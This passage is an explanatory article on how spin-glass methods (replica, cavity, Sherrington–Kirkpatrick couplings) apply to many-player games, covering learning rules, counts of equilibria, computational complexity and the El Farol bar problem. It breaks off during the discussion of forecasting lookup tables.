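# Replica and Cavity Methods for Games Among Many Unequally Coupled Players

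## Games, learning rules and spin glasses: the background

The replica and cavity methods are techniques from statistical physics for calculating how a very large system behaves when the strength of interaction between its parts varies randomly from pair to pair. Physicists developed them for spin glasses, a family of magnetic alloys, and from the late 1990s applied them to games, situations in which each participant's reward depends on what the others choose. A crowd in which everyone benefits from imitating some people and avoiding others has much the same mathematical form as such an alloy. In favourable cases, the methods give formulas for how well the players do on average, how much they waste, and the point at which their collective behaviour changes abruptly.

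Spin-glass theory dates from 1975, when Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed the first model and David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick, in *Solvable model of a spin-glass*, proposed a simpler one in which every atom acts on every other. *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025) traces the field back to these two papers. Giorgio Parisi found the correct low-temperature solution of the simpler model around 1980, and by the mid-1980s he, Marc Mézard and Miguel Virasoro had rederived it by the cavity method. The games came from economics. In 1994 W. Brian Arthur published the El Farol problem, in which a hundred people decide every week whether to visit a bar with room for sixty. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified it in 1997 into the minority game, where whoever picks the less popular of two options wins. In 1999 and 2000 Challet, Matteo Marsili and Riccardo Zecchina used replicas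 to solve the minority game and a modified El Farol problem. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, put Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's random couplings into the players' payoffs and called the result the SK-game. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, extended it to players who lean towards one option from the start.

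### Players, payoffs and learning

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives each player a numerical payoff for every combination of actions. Most games in this literature have many players and only two actions, written −1 and +1. A player who always takes the same action follows a pure strategy, and one who randomises follows a mixed strategy. With two actions, a mixed strategy can be described by one number, the mean choice m = 2x − 1, where x is the probability of choosing +1. The mean choice ranges from −1 (always choosing −1) to +1 (always choosing +1), and it is 0 when both actions are equally likely.

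A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, at which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may use mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no equilibrium in pure actions, because at least one player would always rather switch. Its only equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability 1/3.

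Even if an equilibrium exists, players may not reach it. Complicated games can have many equilibria, and Chan and Galla point out that the computing time of algorithms for finding them typically grows exponentially with the size of the game. Most of the work here therefore addresses the more modest question of where players end up if they simply learn from experience.

In the usual learning rule each player keeps a score for each action, and after every round adds the payoff that the action earned, or would have earned, against what the others did. The player then turns the two scores q₊ and q₋ into a probability by the logit rule:

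$$x = \frac{e^{\beta q_+}}{e^{\beta q_+} + e^{\beta q_-}}$$

The number β measures how sharply the player favours the better score. If the scores are 3 for +1 and 2 for −1, the player chooses +1 with probability 0.62 at β = 0.5 and 0.98 at β = 4. At β = 0 the scores make no difference. The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, and the mean choice is m = tanh(β(q₊ − q₋)/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to +1.

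Players may also forget. Let a player lose a share δ of each old score every round, and let +1 keep paying g more than −1. The gap between the scores then grows until loss balances gain, at g/δ, and the mean choice settles at

$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{g}{2\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta}{\beta}.$$

The ratio λ is the forgetting rate. With g = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the score gap settles at 2, λ is 0.2, and the player picks the better action about 73% of the time. The player picks the worse action the other 27% of the time, which is why a resting point of learning is in general only near a Nash equilibrium when λ is small. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' model, players average past payoffs instead of adding them up, so 1/β replaces λ. The two conventions describe nearly the same behaviour, but the difference is easy to miss when comparing formulas.

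### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet

A spin glass is typically a metal such as copper with a few per cent of magnetic atoms, such as manganese, scattered through it. Each magnetic atom acts like a compass needle. The interaction between two of them favours pointing the same way or opposite ways, depending on the distance between them. Because the atoms are scattered and cannot move, the pattern of interactions is irregular and permanent.

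Sherrington and Kirkpatrick kept only the outline of this. Their model has N spins, each with a value s_i of +1 or −1, and a random coupling J_ij for every pair, with J_ij = J_ji. The couplings follow a bell curve with mean zero and typical size 1/√N. A configuration, that is, a choice of value for every spin, has the energy

$$H = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j ,$$

so a pair with a positive coupling lowers the energy by agreeing and a pair with a negative one by differing. The size 1/√N keeps the model sensible as it grows. The other spins act on spin i through the sum h_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j, which has N − 1 terms of random sign, and such a sum is typically √N times as large as a single term. With 10,000 spins each coupling is about 0.01 and the sum is about 1. Couplings of fixed size would make the sum grow without limit, and couplings of size 1/N would make it vanish.

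At temperature T the magnet takes each configuration with probability proportional to e^(−H/T). When T is high, all configurations are about equally likely. As T falls to zero, the probability concentrates on the ground states, the configurations of lowest energy. There are two of them because reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged. With the other spins held fixed, spin i has average value tanh(h_i/T).

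This is the same formula as the learners'. Suppose player i earns J_ij from player j when they make the same choice and loses J_ij when they differ. Player i's total payoff is then s_i h_i, so choosing +1 instead of −1 raises it by 2h_i, and a player facing a steady h_i settles at m_i = tanh(h_i/λ).

| In the magnet | In the game |
|---|---|
| spin s_i | player i's choice |
| coupling J_ij | how much j's choice changes i's gain from +1 over −1 |
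| sum h_i | half of what i gains by choosing +1 over −1 |
| average spin | mean choice m_i |
| temperature T | forgetting rate λ, or 1/β when players average their payoffs |
| energy H | minus half the players' total payoff, if J_ij = J_ji |
| ground state | the choices with the highest total payoff, if J_ij = J_ji |

The last two rows hold only under a condition, and most of the analogy's problems come from that condition. Suppose first that J_ij = J_ji for every pair, so that the reciprocity Γ, the correlation between J_ij and J_ji, is 1. When player i switches, i's payoff changes by −2s_i h_i and the energy changes by +2s_i h_i. Every switch that raises a player's payoff therefore lowers the energy by the same amount, so players who switch one at a time for their own gain all descend the same function.

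Selfish play can settle in a state that does not have the lowest energy. Take four players in two pairs, with a coupling of 3 inside each pair and 1 between any two players from different pairs. If one pair chooses +1 and the other −1, each player earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and would earn −1 by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with energy −2. If all four choose alike, each earns 5 and the energy is −10. Selfish players can stay in the first state forever, whereas a magnet with the same couplings at low temperature would, given enough time, almost always be found with all its spins aligned.

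When J_ij and J_ji differ, there may be no common function that falls whenever a player switches to a better choice. With J_12 = 1 and J_21 = −1, player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to differ from player 1. At every pair of pure choices one of them would rather switch, so the switching never ends and no function can fall at every step. A benevolent planner's objective is still well defined, because the total payoff depends only on the sums J_ij + J_ji (here zero), but it differs from what the individuals want. De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, treat this as the general situation in economics: players have conflicting goals, their equilibria usually differ from the social optimum, and there is in general no global energy function to minimise. They add that people's choices also depend on what they expect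 to happen, whereas a spin's state depends at most on the past.

Temperature is also a looser match than the table suggests. The sharpness β was introduced to the minority game as an inverse temperature, but Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues report in *Statistical mechanics of competitive resource allocation using agent-based models* that it does not affect the location of the game's phase transition or, in one of the two phases, the stationary state. In this game β works more like the length of time over which players average out noise. Also, a magnet's average spins only approximately obey m_i = tanh(Σ_j J_ij m_j/T), because each spin's influence on the others comes back to it. The cavity method exists largely to keep track of this returning influence. For slow learners in the SK-game, the corresponding equation is exact, as Bouchaud (2026) notes in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*.

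### Fixed randomness and large numbers

A game with 100 players who all affect one another has 9,900 couplings. Nobody could map how the outcome depends on all of them, and we would learn little from the map. The ecologist Robert May faced the same problem with large food webs. He drew the couplings at random and studied how the outcome depends on a few summary statistics, such as the variance and reciprocity of the couplings. Chan and Galla adopt this approach.

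Physicists call random numbers of this kind quenched disorder. They are drawn once and stay fixed while the spins fluctuate or the players learn. Castellani and Cavagna's *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* contrasts this with annealed disorder, where the couplings vary as fast as the spins do. If a game's payoffs changed at random every week, players could learn nothing useful from their history with a rival.

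The other simplification is to let N go to infinity. A game without disorder shows why this helps. Suppose every player gains J₀M by choosing +1 and loses as much by choosing −1, where M is the average choice of the whole crowd. In an infinite crowd the randomness in individual choices averages out, so M equals the mean choice m that all players share, and m must satisfy m = tanh(J₀m/λ). For J₀/λ = 0.9 the only solution is m = 0, and everyone plays at random. At 1.1 there are two further solutions, m = ±0.50, and at 1.5 they are ±0.86. The crowd settles on one of these two. The curve of m against J₀/λ has a corner at J₀/λ = 1, and a point where some quantity per player changes in this non-smooth way is a phase transition. In a finite crowd the curve bends smoothly, and the bend sharpens as N grows. Disordered games also have phase transitions. Chakraborti and colleagues place the minority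 game's transition at an information ratio α (public signals per player) of 0.3374. Below this value, an outsider who sees the public signal can forecast nothing about which side will win.

With disorder there is a further worry. Every draw of the couplings is a different game, so why should a formula for "the" game exist? Because many quantities per player are self-averaging: they take the same value in almost every large draw. Castellani and Cavagna give the intuition for ordinary magnets, where only neighbours interact. Cut the sample into many large blocks, and the total is a sum of nearly independent contributions, whose fluctuations average out. That argument fails when everybody interacts with everybody, since no block is then separate from the rest. Guerra and Toninelli, in *The Thermodynamic Limit in Mean Field Spin Glass Models*, supply a proof for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.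 They compare one large system with two smaller independent ones to show that the average ground-state energy per spin tends to a limit, and they bound the chance that a single draw strays from the average by more than u:

$$\text{probability} \le e^{-Nu^2/2}.$$

For a deviation of 0.1 this is under 1% at N = 1,000 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at N = 10,000. The limit also exists for some non-Gaussian couplings, such as those of equal size with random signs.

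To find a ground state, physicists study the partition function Z, the sum of e^(−H/T) over all 2^N configurations. Z lies between its largest term and 2^N times that term, so (T/N) log Z exceeds the maximum of −H/N by at most T log 2, which is 0.007 at T = 0.01. The minimum energy can therefore be approximated by computing a sum instead of solving an optimisation problem. The free energy per spin, −(T/N) log Z, is self-averaging, but Z is not. At N = 1,000, if (1/N) log Z differs by only 0.01 between two draws, Z differs by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, so a few rare draws can dominate the average of Z. This shapes all the later calculations, because one has to average log Z instead, which is much harder. The replica method is a way to do this.

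### What "exact solution" means

An exact solution in this field is a formula, or a small set of equations, for quantities per player. It holds for almost every game from a stated random family in the limit of infinitely many players. Sherrington, in *The Minority Game*, describes deriving such a solution as replacing the individual variables with a few large-scale ones that determine each other. The crowd with the uniform J₀ is the simplest example, with one equation for m replacing the N unknown mean choices.

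A solution that is exact in this sense has not necessarily been proved. In 1975 Sherrington and Kirkpatrick derived a formula for the free energy of their "solvable" model, but they noticed that it gave a negative entropy at low temperature. This is impossible, because the entropy is the logarithm of a number of configurations. Parisi's replacement formula agreed excellently with computer simulations, but its mathematical meaning remained obscure (Panchenko 2012, *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*). It was proved only in the 2000s and is now a theorem at every temperature (*Free energy fluctuations in SK and related spin glass models*, 2025). Most solutions of games are somewhere between an unproved formula and a theorem. Sherrington writes that the equations for learning in the minority game are "believed to be exact", and supports this with simulations.

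At zero temperature, Parisi's formula puts the ground-state energy at −0.7631 per spin. In a large game with fully reciprocal couplings, no arrangement of choices can therefore give the average player more than about 1.526, whichever game is drawn. The best possible average is slightly lower in smaller games, by about 0.07 with 100 players and 0.015 with 1,000, according to a fit quoted by Garnier-Brun and colleagues. The formula does not give the choices that achieve this maximum. They differ from draw to draw, and finding the best ones for a given set of couplings takes time exponential in N with the methods Garnier-Brun and colleagues have in mind.

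## Why unequal pairwise interactions defeat elementary analysis

When every pair of players has the same coupling J₀/N, the game is easy to solve because all players face the same sum h_i. The single equation m = tanh(J₀m/λ) then describes every player.

Repeated substitution solves this equation. At J₀/λ = 0.5, a first guess of m = 0.8 gives 0.38, 0.19 and 0.09, and the values shrink to zero. At J₀/λ = 2, a guess of 0.1 gives 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles at 0.958, while a guess of −0.1 leads to −0.958. The behavior changes at J₀/λ = 1 because tanh(x) is close to x when x is small, so each substitution multiplies a small m by about J₀/λ. At J₀/λ = 2, each player's payoff in the coordinated state is J₀m² per round, 92% of the payoff under perfect agreement.

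Unequal couplings are manageable if players come in K types and the coupling between two players depends only on their types. All players of one type then face the same sum, so K equations suffice. But if every pair has its own coupling, there are as many types as players, so grouping them doesn't help. Replacing the couplings by their average doesn't help either. If they average zero, this predicts that players choose at random and earn nothing, whereas learners with fully reciprocal couplings earn about 1.4 each.

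### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game

Chan and Galla build the game from ordinary two-player games. Each player picks one action per round and uses it against all the others at once. Against player j, player i has four possible payoffs, one for each combination of choices, and any four numbers can be written as

$$a(s_i, s_j) = c + b\,s_i + d\,s_j + J\,s_i s_j .$$

Learning depends only on what i gains by choosing +1 over −1, which is 2b + 2Js_j, so the constants c and d drop out. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation might pay 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5 and cooperating with a defector 0. If +1 means cooperation, then c = 2.25, b = −0.75, d = 1.75 and J = −0.25. The term d is the benefit i gets from j's cooperation whatever i does, and it is the main reason mutual defection is a bad outcome. Results about learning in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick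 game therefore hold for any d, but results about total payoff assume d = 0.

The original game of Garnier-Brun and colleagues also has b = 0, so neither action is better in itself:

| Payoff to i | j chooses +1 | j chooses −1 |
|---|---|---|
| i chooses +1 | J_ij | −J_ij |
| i chooses −1 | −J_ij | J_ij |

Chan and Galla use the gain 2J_ij as their coefficient, so a forgetting rate in their formulas corresponds to twice that rate here. They also allow random biases b, which sum to a fixed bias for each player.

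The couplings follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ²/N, and the correlation between J_ij and J_ji is Γ. Only the ratio of σ to λ matters, so σ can be set to 1. One way to draw such a game is to give each pair two independent random numbers of variance 1, S for a shared interest and A for a conflict, and set

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\Gamma}{2}}\,S + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\Gamma}{2}}\,A\right),\qquad J_{ji} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\Gamma}{2}}\,S - \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\Gamma}{2}}\,A\right).$$

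At Γ = 1 only S remains and each pair has a common interest, either in matching or in differing. At Γ = −1 only A remains and every pair plays matching pennies, the game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. With couplings of size 1, the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

| Choices | Both want to match (J₁₂ = J₂₁ = 1) | Both want to differ (J₁₂ = J₂₁ = −1) | Matching pennies (J₁₂ = 1, J₂₁ = −1) |
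|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| +1, −1 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| −1, +1 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Values of Γ in between give a mixture. At Γ = 0.5, J_ij and J_ji have the same sign in two thirds of the pairs. In the other third the signs differ, and the two players play something like matching pennies with unequal stakes.

### A frustrated triangle

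Shared interests within every pair don't guarantee harmony among three players. Let 1 and 2 want to match, 2 and 3 want to match, and 1 and 3 want to differ, all with strength 1. The eight outcomes are:

| Choices of 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 | Total | Unsatisfied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| + + − | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2–3 |
| + − − | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 1–2 |
| − − − | 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
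| − − + | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2–3 |
| − + + | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 1–2 |
| + − + | −2, −2, −2 | −6 | all |
| − + − | −2, −2, −2 | −6 | all |

If all three couplings were positive, the players could each earn 2. Here the product of the couplings is negative, so at least one pair always loses from its interaction, which is called frustration. Six of the eight outcomes are Nash equilibria with the same total, and their payoffs differ only in who gets the 2. The other two players each earn 0 and would still earn 0 if they switched alone, so they have no reason to stay or to move. The first six rows form a ring, in which one such switch leads from each outcome to the next, and from the last back to the first.

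In a large random game with Γ = 1, half of all triangles are frustrated. With 100 players, about 81,000 triangles are frustrated, and each pair of players belongs to about 49 of them.

### Many parameters and no typical player

The resting points of a game with unequal couplings solve N equations, m_i = tanh(Σ_j J_ij m_j/λ), in which every unknown affects every other. These equations can often be solved numerically for one game, but the solution would not apply to another game with different values for its N(N − 1) couplings.

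There is also no representative player. If everyone has made a definite choice, unrelated to the couplings, the sums h_i follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At λ = 0.5, the roughly 32% of players whose sums exceed 1 in absolute value have mean choices beyond ±0.96. About 8% have sums within ±0.1 and choose almost at random, with mean choices within ±0.2. A player with the average sum, h = 0, would be exactly undecided, and few players are close to that.

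An incentive shared by all players doesn't remove this variety. Garnier-Brun and colleagues add a uniform coupling J₀/N to the random ones. With 10,000 players and J₀ = 1, the common part of each coupling is 0.0001 and the random part is typically 0.01. With full reciprocity and no noise, the average choice stays at zero when J₀ is at most 1. Above 1, one choice gains a majority, but a finite fraction of players still make the other choice because of their own couplings.

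Assuming a bell curve for h_i and calculating the spread of mean choices from it also fails for most values of Γ, because each player's sum depends partly on that player's own behaviour. Player i's choice shifts player j's sum by J_ji m_i. This shifts j's mean choice by χ J_ji m_i, where χ is the susceptibility, the response to a small push. The change in j's choice then shifts i's sum by χ J_ij J_ji m_i. Each of these feedback terms is only about 1/N in size. But J_ij J_ji averages Γ/N, so the N terms add up to about Γχm_i, which doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. The terms cancel only at Γ = 0.

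### Too many equilibria

A combination of pure choices is an equilibrium if s_i h_i is positive for every player, meaning that everyone already prefers what they are doing. At Γ = 0 the sums h_i are independent, and each has the right sign with probability 1/2. Each of the 2^N combinations is therefore an equilibrium with probability 2^(−N), so a game has exactly one pure equilibrium on average, however many players it has.

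At Γ = 1 the same coupling enters both h_i and h_j, so if one player is satisfied, the others are slightly more likely to be satisfied too. Each pair adds a correlation of only 1/N, but there are about N²/2 pairs. The average number of equilibria grows like e^(ΣN), where Garnier-Brun and colleagues quote

$$\Sigma = -\tfrac12\Gamma x^2 + \log 2 + \log\Phi(\Gamma x), \qquad x\,\Phi(\Gamma x) = \Phi'(\Gamma x),$$

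and Φ(y) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable lies below y. At Γ = 1 the solution is x = 0.506 and Σ = 0.1992. At Γ = 0.5, Σ is about 0.122. For 100 players this means roughly 450 million equilibria at Γ = 1 and 200,000 at Γ = 0.5. Their own counts in simulated games of 40 players fit the formula well.

These equilibria are also rare, making up only about one in 3 × 10²¹ combinations at Γ = 1 and N = 100. If we know only that the players will reach an equilibrium, we therefore know a lot about each player's position but very little about the outcome.

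When Γ is negative, the only equilibrium left in the limit of many players is the one in which everyone randomises equally. The difficulty is instead to determine whether learning settles there, which depends on the equilibrium's stability.

### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For games like these, tractability depends on what one wants to find.

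The best joint outcome is the hardest to find. *On the computational complexity of ising spin glass models* (1982) shows that finding a spin glass's ground state is NP-hard on a three-dimensional lattice, and on a two-dimensional one in a magnetic field. A polynomial algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and hardly anyone expects that to be possible. A game in which every player may affect every other includes those lattices as special cases, with most couplings set to zero. Frustration makes the problem hard. For two-action pairwise games, *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (2023) gives a polynomial algorithm for the best outcome when every pair wants to match, and shows that the problem is NP-hard when every pair wants to differ.

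At Γ = 1, players reach a pure equilibrium by switching one at a time for their own gain, but this can take a long time. If all couplings are negative, finding one is the same as Local Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two sides so that moving any single node would not increase the total weight of the links across the split. According to *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023), this problem is complete for the class PLS even if no node has more than five neighbours, meaning it is as hard as any search for a point that no small step improves. In some networks, the switching takes exponentially many steps. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved PLS-completeness for congestion games, where payoffs depend on how many others use the same road or resource.

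The remaining problem is to find any equilibrium, mixed ones included. It fits the complexity class PPAD, which contains search problems whose solutions must exist for the same combinatorial reason as Nash equilibria. NP-hardness doesn't fit because NP is about yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in their class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

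The main theorems on the hardness of computing a Nash equilibrium differ in the number of players and the error they allow. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for four players when only exponentially small errors are allowed. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) describes how others soon extended this result to three players, then addresses the two-player case. For two players with n actions each, the problem remains PPAD-complete even with an error as large as one over a power of n, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). With a constant error, a known algorithm takes somewhat more than polynomial time, and Rubinstein showed, under a complexity assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for small constants.

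All of those games have few players and many actions, the reverse of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) gives the closest result, for games with many players, two actions each and payoffs that are sums over pairs. It considers states in which no player ever uses an action that falls short of their best one by more than a given tolerance. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, finding such a state is PPAD-hard for any tolerance below 1/3 and takes polynomial time at 1/3.

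Reciprocity matters as well. Cai and Daskalakis, in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, sorted pairwise games by the kind of interaction within each pair:

- If every pair plays a zero-sum game, an equilibrium takes polynomial time to find, and a broad class of simple learning rules converges to one. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, give a method based on linear programming.
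- If every pair has identical payoffs, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.
- If some pairs are zero-sum and others have identical payoffs, finding any equilibrium is PPAD-complete. This is true even of three groups whose members cooperate among themselves and compete with outsiders. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) extends the hardness to opposing teams, even if the equilibrium need only be approximate.

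The zero-sum result covers Γ = −1, with or without biases, because we can choose the irrelevant constants d so that each pair's payoffs cancel. Values of Γ between −1 and 1 give the mixed kind.

Finding some equilibrium of the unbiased Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game is trivial. If everyone else plays both actions with equal probability, player i is indifferent, so m_i = 0 for all i is an equilibrium at every Γ. The PPAD-hardness of finding some equilibrium concerns games with biases. In the unbiased game, it can still be hard to find a pure equilibrium or a good one.

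### Are typical games easier?

A hardness theorem shows only that some instances are difficult, and those may be elaborate constructions, such as games whose players simulate the gates of a circuit. Games with random couplings could be much easier, and this has been proved in several cases.

*Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (2016) proves that, for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick couplings, with high probability every sequence of improving single switches ends after at most about N¹⁵ steps. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) lowers the exponent to 7.83 for complete networks with random weights. For 100 players the improved bound is still about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps, which is too loose to estimate the actual time. The 2016 paper conjectures that the actual number of steps is close to N, up to powers of log N. Typical games at Γ = 1 therefore have no exponentially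 long improvement paths, and selfish players reach a pure equilibrium reasonably fast, though usually not a very good one.

The exponential time that Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe is for finding the exact best joint outcome. A nearly optimal one can be found much faster. Montanari (2018), in *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, gave an algorithm that, with probability approaching 1 as N grows, comes within any chosen fraction of the optimum in time proportional to N². An outcome within 1% has an average payoff of about 1.51, compared with 1.526 at the optimum. The constant in front of N² depends on the chosen fraction, and *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2026) presents a method whose running time is also polynomial in the required accuracy. A planner could therefore get close to the optimum without exponential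 computing power, but would still need to know all the couplings and be able to tell everyone what to do. Those are probably the greater obstacles in an economy.

Two-player games with random payoffs took longer. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that n × n games with normally distributed payoffs usually have an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions, and that searching through pairs of actions finds it quickly. But the search fails with probability at most about 1/log n, and the fallback, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, can take up to about 2.598ⁿ steps. The best provable bound on the average running time was therefore still exponential.

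Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, overcame this for games in which each payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, some cell gives both players 1, and that cell is a pure equilibrium. With n actions per player, the chance that no such cell exists is (1 − p²)^(n²), which is at most e^(−p²n²). For n = 100 and p = 0.1 this bound is e^(−100), and the fallback algorithm takes about e^(95.5) steps. The product is about 0.01, so the fallback adds almost nothing to the average running time. For smaller p they look for cycles of actions that form mixed equilibria. Their algorithm takes polynomial time on average for nearly all ways in which p can depend on n, except around p ≈ 1/√n and p ≈ 1/n. In the worst case, games with payoffs 0 and 1 are as hard to solve as games with general payoffs.

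*Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) studies games with many players and two actions each, where payoffs are drawn independently for each player and each of the 2^N outcomes. If ties never occur, the number of pure equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of games have none. If two payoffs tie with probability t, there are about (1 + t)^N pure equilibria, which is 4 × 10¹⁷ for 100 players and t = 1/2. These games can also contain traps, which are sets of outcomes that improving switches never leave. The paper proves that when the next player to move is picked at random, play almost surely reaches an equilibrium before any trap, for every t strictly between 0 and 1. The random order matters, because other work found that play fails to converge in large games without ties if players take turns in a fixed cycle.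 The theorem sets no limit on how long play takes to reach an equilibrium.

None of this carries over easily to unequal couplings. With independent payoffs, when one other player switches, player i's payoffs are drawn anew. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, a switch by player j changes them by only a tiny amount, 2J_ij, so neighbouring outcomes have closely related payoffs. Independent payoffs also have no analogue of Γ. The positive results that use these couplings are for Γ = 1, where a common energy function exists.

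### What a statistical description can replace

A statistical treatment replaces the N(N − 1) couplings with a few numbers, such as Γ and the spread of the biases. It applies only to games that resemble a typical sample from the assumed distribution. A network with a strict hierarchy, or one designed by an opponent, does not, so the worst-case theorems remain the relevant results for such games.

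The lack of a representative player is a smaller problem, because we can instead solve for the whole distribution of h_i and m_i across players. This distribution must be self-consistent, meaning that players with those mean choices would produce the same distribution, including the feedback each player's choice has on itself through the others. The solution can give the fraction of undecided players without identifying any of them.

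When a game has many equilibria, statistical methods can count them and give the payoff of the most common kind. But which one the players reach, and so who wins and who loses, depends on where they start and on the details of the couplings. Players can therefore learn little about their own payoffs from the overall distribution.

The statistical theory does not change how hard it is to compute a solution for one given game, but it helps indirectly. Montanari's algorithm takes the actual couplings as input and passes messages between the players. At low temperature it also produces approximate solutions of the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer equations, which physicists wrote for the average spins of one particular magnet.

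## The El Farol problem rewritten with pairwise couplings

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, the modeller draws the couplings directly. The El Farol problem starts without couplings, because people care only about how many others turn up. But once each person has their own rule for deciding whether to go, one person's choice matters more to some people than to others, and we can calculate by how much.

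### Arthur's bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, assumed that an evening at the bar is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of the 100 people come. Nobody communicates beforehand, and people know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and stays home if they expect more.

No forecast can be right if everyone uses it. If all 100 people expect an attendance of 40, they all go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does. The best forecast for each person depends on the forecasts other people use, which nobody knows.

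Arthur therefore gave each simulated person their own set of forecasting rules (for example 6, 12 or 23) from a pool of several dozen. Each person followed whichever of their rules was most accurate at the time. Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. The rule "same as last week" gives 35, so a person using it goes to the bar, while the rule "same as five weeks ago" gives 76, so a person using it stays at home.

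Attendance in these simulations never settled down, but it averaged 60. On average, 60% of the rules in use forecast less than 60 and 40% forecast more, although the rules in each group kept changing. Arthur attributed this to feedback. If 70% of the rules forecast more than 60 for a while, only about 30 people would come, which would improve the record of rules that forecast about 30 and bring people back. He added that making this argument exact seemed non-trivial.

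Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, analyzes a version of the El Farol problem in which each player chooses a forecast and incurs a loss equal to the distance between that forecast and the actual attendance. The game has only mixed equilibria, and in all of them the median attendance is exactly 60 and the mean is within 1 of 60. He also argues that Arthur's agents behave like players who respond to past attendance, giving recent weeks more weight, and that the long-run distribution of attendance therefore converges to the set of equilibria.

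When Zambrano reran Arthur's code for 10,000 weeks, median attendance was 60, the mean 59.07 and the standard deviation 12.8. The median and mean fit his theory, but the standard deviation is too large for a mixed equilibrium. If 100 people randomise independently, each adds at most 1/4 to the variance of attendance, so the standard deviation can't exceed 5. The simulated people's choices must therefore be positively correlated. Attendance also crossed its median 7,901 times, against about 5,000 expected in a random sequence, so busy weeks tended to alternate with quiet ones.

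The equilibria are different if players want a good evening rather than an accurate forecast. If 60 people still fit comfortably, any arrangement in which the same 60 always go and the other 40 never do is a pure equilibrium. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such arrangements, and all of them fill the bar to its comfortable limit, but the players have no way to agree on one.

### Why the average explains little

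Challet, Marsili and Ottino, in *Shedding light on El Farol*, argue that the average attendance needs hardly any explanation. If each of 100 people has a fixed forecast for every possible attendance record, and each forecast is a random whole number from 0 to 100, then a forecast is below 60 with probability 60/101. People go when their forecast is below 60, so the average attendance is 59.4 without anyone learning anything.

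Arthur's result is somewhat stronger than this, because he reported that the rules in the pool did not need to be balanced. Learning can correct a bias, but only within limits. Challet and colleagues simulated a bar with 60 seats and varied the number of customers, whose rules send them there half the time. So the rules are unbiased when there are 120 customers. When customers remembered two weeks, average attendance stayed close to 60 for a range of customer numbers around 120. This range shrank with longer memories.

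People may also get the average right while failing to coordinate. Zambrano cites experiments by Leady (2002) in which human players produced an average attendance of about 60% without approaching any equilibrium. A bar that alternates between 20 and 100 visitors averages 60, but has 40 empty seats one week and 40 people too many the next. The size of the fluctuations is therefore a better measure of coordination than the average.

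### From forecasts to lookup tables

Arthur's model is hard to analyse partly because there are so many possible forecasting rules. Even if people remember only last week's attendance, there are 101¹⁰¹, or about 3 × 10²⁰², ways to assign a forecast to each possible attendance figure.

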